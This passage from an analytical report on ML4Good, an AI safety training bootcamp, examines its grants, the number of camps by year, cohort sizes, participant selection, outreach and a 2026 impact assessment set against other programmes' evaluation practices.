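Open Philanthropy gave ML4Good £114,504 in January 2025, according to *ML4Good*, an entry in its grants database. That was enough for four or five average camps. It later gave another £709,496 over two years, a grant that Good Ventures also lists. Both grants went to ML4Good itself, whereas the known grants of 2023 and 2024 went to local hosts. ML4Good could now plan several camps at once without a separate grant for each country.

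One year's share of the larger grant is £354,748, or about €408,000 at €1.15 to the pound. Twelve average camps a year cost €360,000, leaving about €48,000, which is less than the director's salary of about €69,000. Nine camps would leave about €138,000, enough for two such salaries.

This suggests that the grant could support roughly the number of camps ML4Good ran in 2025, plus a very small permanent team. The comparison is rough because it leaves out employer taxes, insurance, accounting, travel support and the cost of developing new courses, as well as any money from other funders.

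CEEALAR described ML4Good as working on an 18-month grant to run 18 camps. Neither 2025 grant fits that description, because the January grant was far too small for 18 camps and the later one lasts two years. CEEALAR may have been thinking of a different funder or an earlier plan. Eighteen camps in 18 months does match the pace of 12 a year that Oliveira mentioned.

Oliveira would not tell Gaspar the annual budget and named no funders when he asked. She said she had no complaints about the availability of funds and that ML4Good spent its money quickly. Spending quickly gets more camps out of each grant but leaves less in reserve if the next grant comes late. A two-year grant that began in 2025 will run out in 2027, and ML4Good is now hiring teachers for that year.

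### Nine camps or twelve?

The camps that can be identified by place are these:

| Year | Technical track | Governance track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | France (2), Germany | None | 3 |
| By mid-2024, exact date unclear | Switzerland | None | 1 |
| 2024 | United Kingdom (2), Germany, Brazil | None | 4 |
| 2025 | Colombia, Western Europe, Central Europe, Singapore | France | 5 |
| 2026 | Western Europe, Central Europe, South Africa, Canada, United Kingdom, France | Lyon, South Africa, France (2) | 10 |

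The 2026 row shows the camps ML4Good announced, some of which may not have gone ahead. It leaves out the law seminar, which was a different kind of course, and the East Asian camp, which had no date.

Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good was running 12 camps in 2025. In August 2025, ML4Good wrote that it would have run nine by the end of December. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because it is more recent and ML4Good published it when most of the year's camps were over or arranged. Three planned camps may not have gone ahead. Oliveira could also have been counting a grant year or including camps not yet confirmed.

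Even nine may be too high, because ML4Good's count includes a camp in Canada. If that is the camp it later announced for June 2026, the total for 2025 is eight.

ML4Good's total of 15 camps by August 2025 is also higher than the 12 in the table that had taken place by then, so the table is missing at least three. One might be the "ML4Good France 2025" camp that a reader mentions in a comment on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*. But that could equally be another name for the Western European camp, if that camp was in France.

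ML4Good announced six camps for spring 2026, then four more in Europe for September and October. Applications for the later four closed on 1 July (ML4Good, 2026). *Spring '26 bootcamps* places the spring camps in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada, which suggests that the Central European camp was in Germany.

The number of camps grew quickly until 2025 and then more slowly. ML4Good ran at least four in 2024 and about eight or nine in 2025, and announced ten with dates for 2026. The largest increase came in the year it first had full-time staff and large grants of its own. Since then it has mostly added new kinds of course, such as the law seminar, and more governance camps.

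### Small cohorts and a growing number of alumni

Cohorts have stayed close to 20 people. The first two French camps averaged 18 participants. By August 2025 ML4Good had more than 300 alumni from 15 camps, or just over 20 per camp, and it still advertised cohorts of about 20 in 2026. Individual camps have ranged from 14 people in Singapore to 26 at the most expensive camp.

ML4Good has grown by holding more camps rather than larger ones, which keeps the groups small enough for discussion and individual help. Each camp needs its own venue and teaching team, so a new one costs nearly as much as the last, with savings mainly on curriculum work.

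AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* gives an estimate of 250 ML4Good students a year, which would fill 12 or 13 camps of 20 people. That is much closer to Oliveira's plan for 2025 than to the nine camps in the August advert, which would have reached about 180 people. The estimate probably comes from the plan, since the Atlas describes another course as due to begin in mid-2025.

By the end of 2026, ML4Good may have had more than 500 alumni. This assumes that all ten camps with set dates that year took place and were nearly full.

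### Selecting participants

A typical camp receives 130 to 150 applications, interviews about 40 applicants and accepts about 20, or 13% to 15% of those who apply.

At nine camps a year, ML4Good's small team would receive around 1,200 to 1,350 applications and hold 360 interviews. At 15 minutes each, the interviews alone would take 90 hours. Oliveira said that people read all the applications and that ML4Good did not use AI to select participants.

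A cohort's size can depend on how many applicants are good enough, not just on the number of beds. A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* who had worked with ML4Good explained that a programme can set a minimum standard and accept everyone who meets it. Out of 100 applicants, 15 might meet it, even if the programme has room for 25. The commenter also thought that standard advertising reaches a limited number of suitable people in any one region.

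If that is right, ML4Good could not easily grow by doubling the size of its European camps. It would have to lower its standard, find new ways to reach people or run camps in new regions. This is a better practical reason for the expansion than any in the 2024 call for partners, although the commenter did not argue this.

### Outreach and overlapping camps

The outreach problem that Oliveira described grew with the number of camps, because each camp needed its own applicants. Staff had not worked out where to find people outside their usual circles or what to tell them.

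ML4Good has since relied on referrals. In its spring 2026 call, it described them as one of the most useful forms of support from the effective altruism community, and for the later camps it also asked readers to post a short notice in their Slack and Discord channels. Both cost almost nothing, but people tend to refer others they already know, so referrals may bring in good applicants without reaching far beyond ML4Good's usual circles.

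The governance track and the law seminar that Hernandez helped lead probably do more, because they are meant for people the coding camps would miss. Job boards can also work. The project manager in *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* found the Lyon camp on the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation connected with effective altruism.

Oliveira added that she was not the most organised person and had not found a system that prevented mistakes when running several camps at once. ML4Good still had this problem in spring 2026, when five of the six camps overlapped with at least one other.

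The September and October timetable was much easier, with at least three full days between each of the four European camps and the next. But the law seminar also took place in September, so staff may still have had to run two courses at once.

ML4Good also saved some work by setting one application deadline for all the camps in a season. People who used its re-application form for autumn 2026 did not have to update their information. This gave ML4Good a group of applicants it had already assessed, which is useful for filling places that might otherwise stay empty.

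### The 2026 impact assessment

ML4Good's calls for applications name some of the places where alumni have gone on to work or study, including the UK AI Safety Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), the European Commission, MATS and CeSIA. The lists show that some alumni entered the field, but not how many. A place at MATS, which is a further training programme, or at CeSIA, which has close ties to the camps, is also weaker evidence than a job with an employer unconnected to ML4Good.

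In 2026 ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. It announced this in a comment on Thomas-Walters's article, which it said had prompted the publication.

The assessment used a survey of alumni, which participants agree to answer after the camp without signing anything. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the survey, published the response rate, and tried to estimate outcomes for people who had not replied. It also calculated a "fully loaded" cost per outcome, which normally includes overheads such as salaries as well as the bills for each camp.

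ML4Good gave no results in the comment, but its account of the method can be compared with what Thomas-Walters found at 17 other programmes:

| Practice | Other programmes, out of 17 | ML4Good, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the survey's response rate | 2 | Yes |
| Publishes a fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 | Yes |
| Publishes caveats with its main figure | 2 | Yes |
| Chose outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 | No |
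| Publishes a comparison group | 0 | No, but plans one for its next cohort |

ML4Good's record is better than most of the field's. It chose its measures before surveying alumni, which prevented it from picking whichever answers looked best. Choosing them before the camp would have been stricter, because by the time of the survey staff had met the alumni and probably knew what many of them were doing.

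The estimate for people who did not reply is also uncertain. Alumni who found work in AI safety may be more willing to answer than those who lost interest. ML4Good therefore had to assume how much the people who replied differed from those who didn't, and the headline result could depend heavily on that assumption.

The lack of a comparison group matters most, because ML4Good selects people who are already motivated. They can answer a survey question about what they would have done without a camp, but they may not know.

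Thomas-Walters warned that most programmes are too small for the near-miss comparison she suggested. ML4Good is better placed than many because it could combine data from nine camps a year, with about 180 participants and about as many rejected interviewees. It would have to allow for differences between regions, and it would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

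The commenter who had worked with ML4Good doubted that comparing the last person accepted with the first person rejected would capture the main benefit. In their view, camps exist mostly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined.

Another reader raised a similar objection, that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find their own way into AI safety, so a programme may make less difference to them than their later success suggests. Thomas-Walters accepted that her method could not measure the average effect on a whole cohort, but answered that it would still help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, which is the decision that matters most for an organisation trying to expand.

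A camp can also change who gets a job without adding anyone to the field, if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters cited a review by Weronika Żurek, who found that AI safety was short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and people who build the field. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If Żurek is right, another 20 junior researchers would add less than a few experienced managers or founders, which supports ML4Good's decision to recruit professionals and plan a camp for founders.
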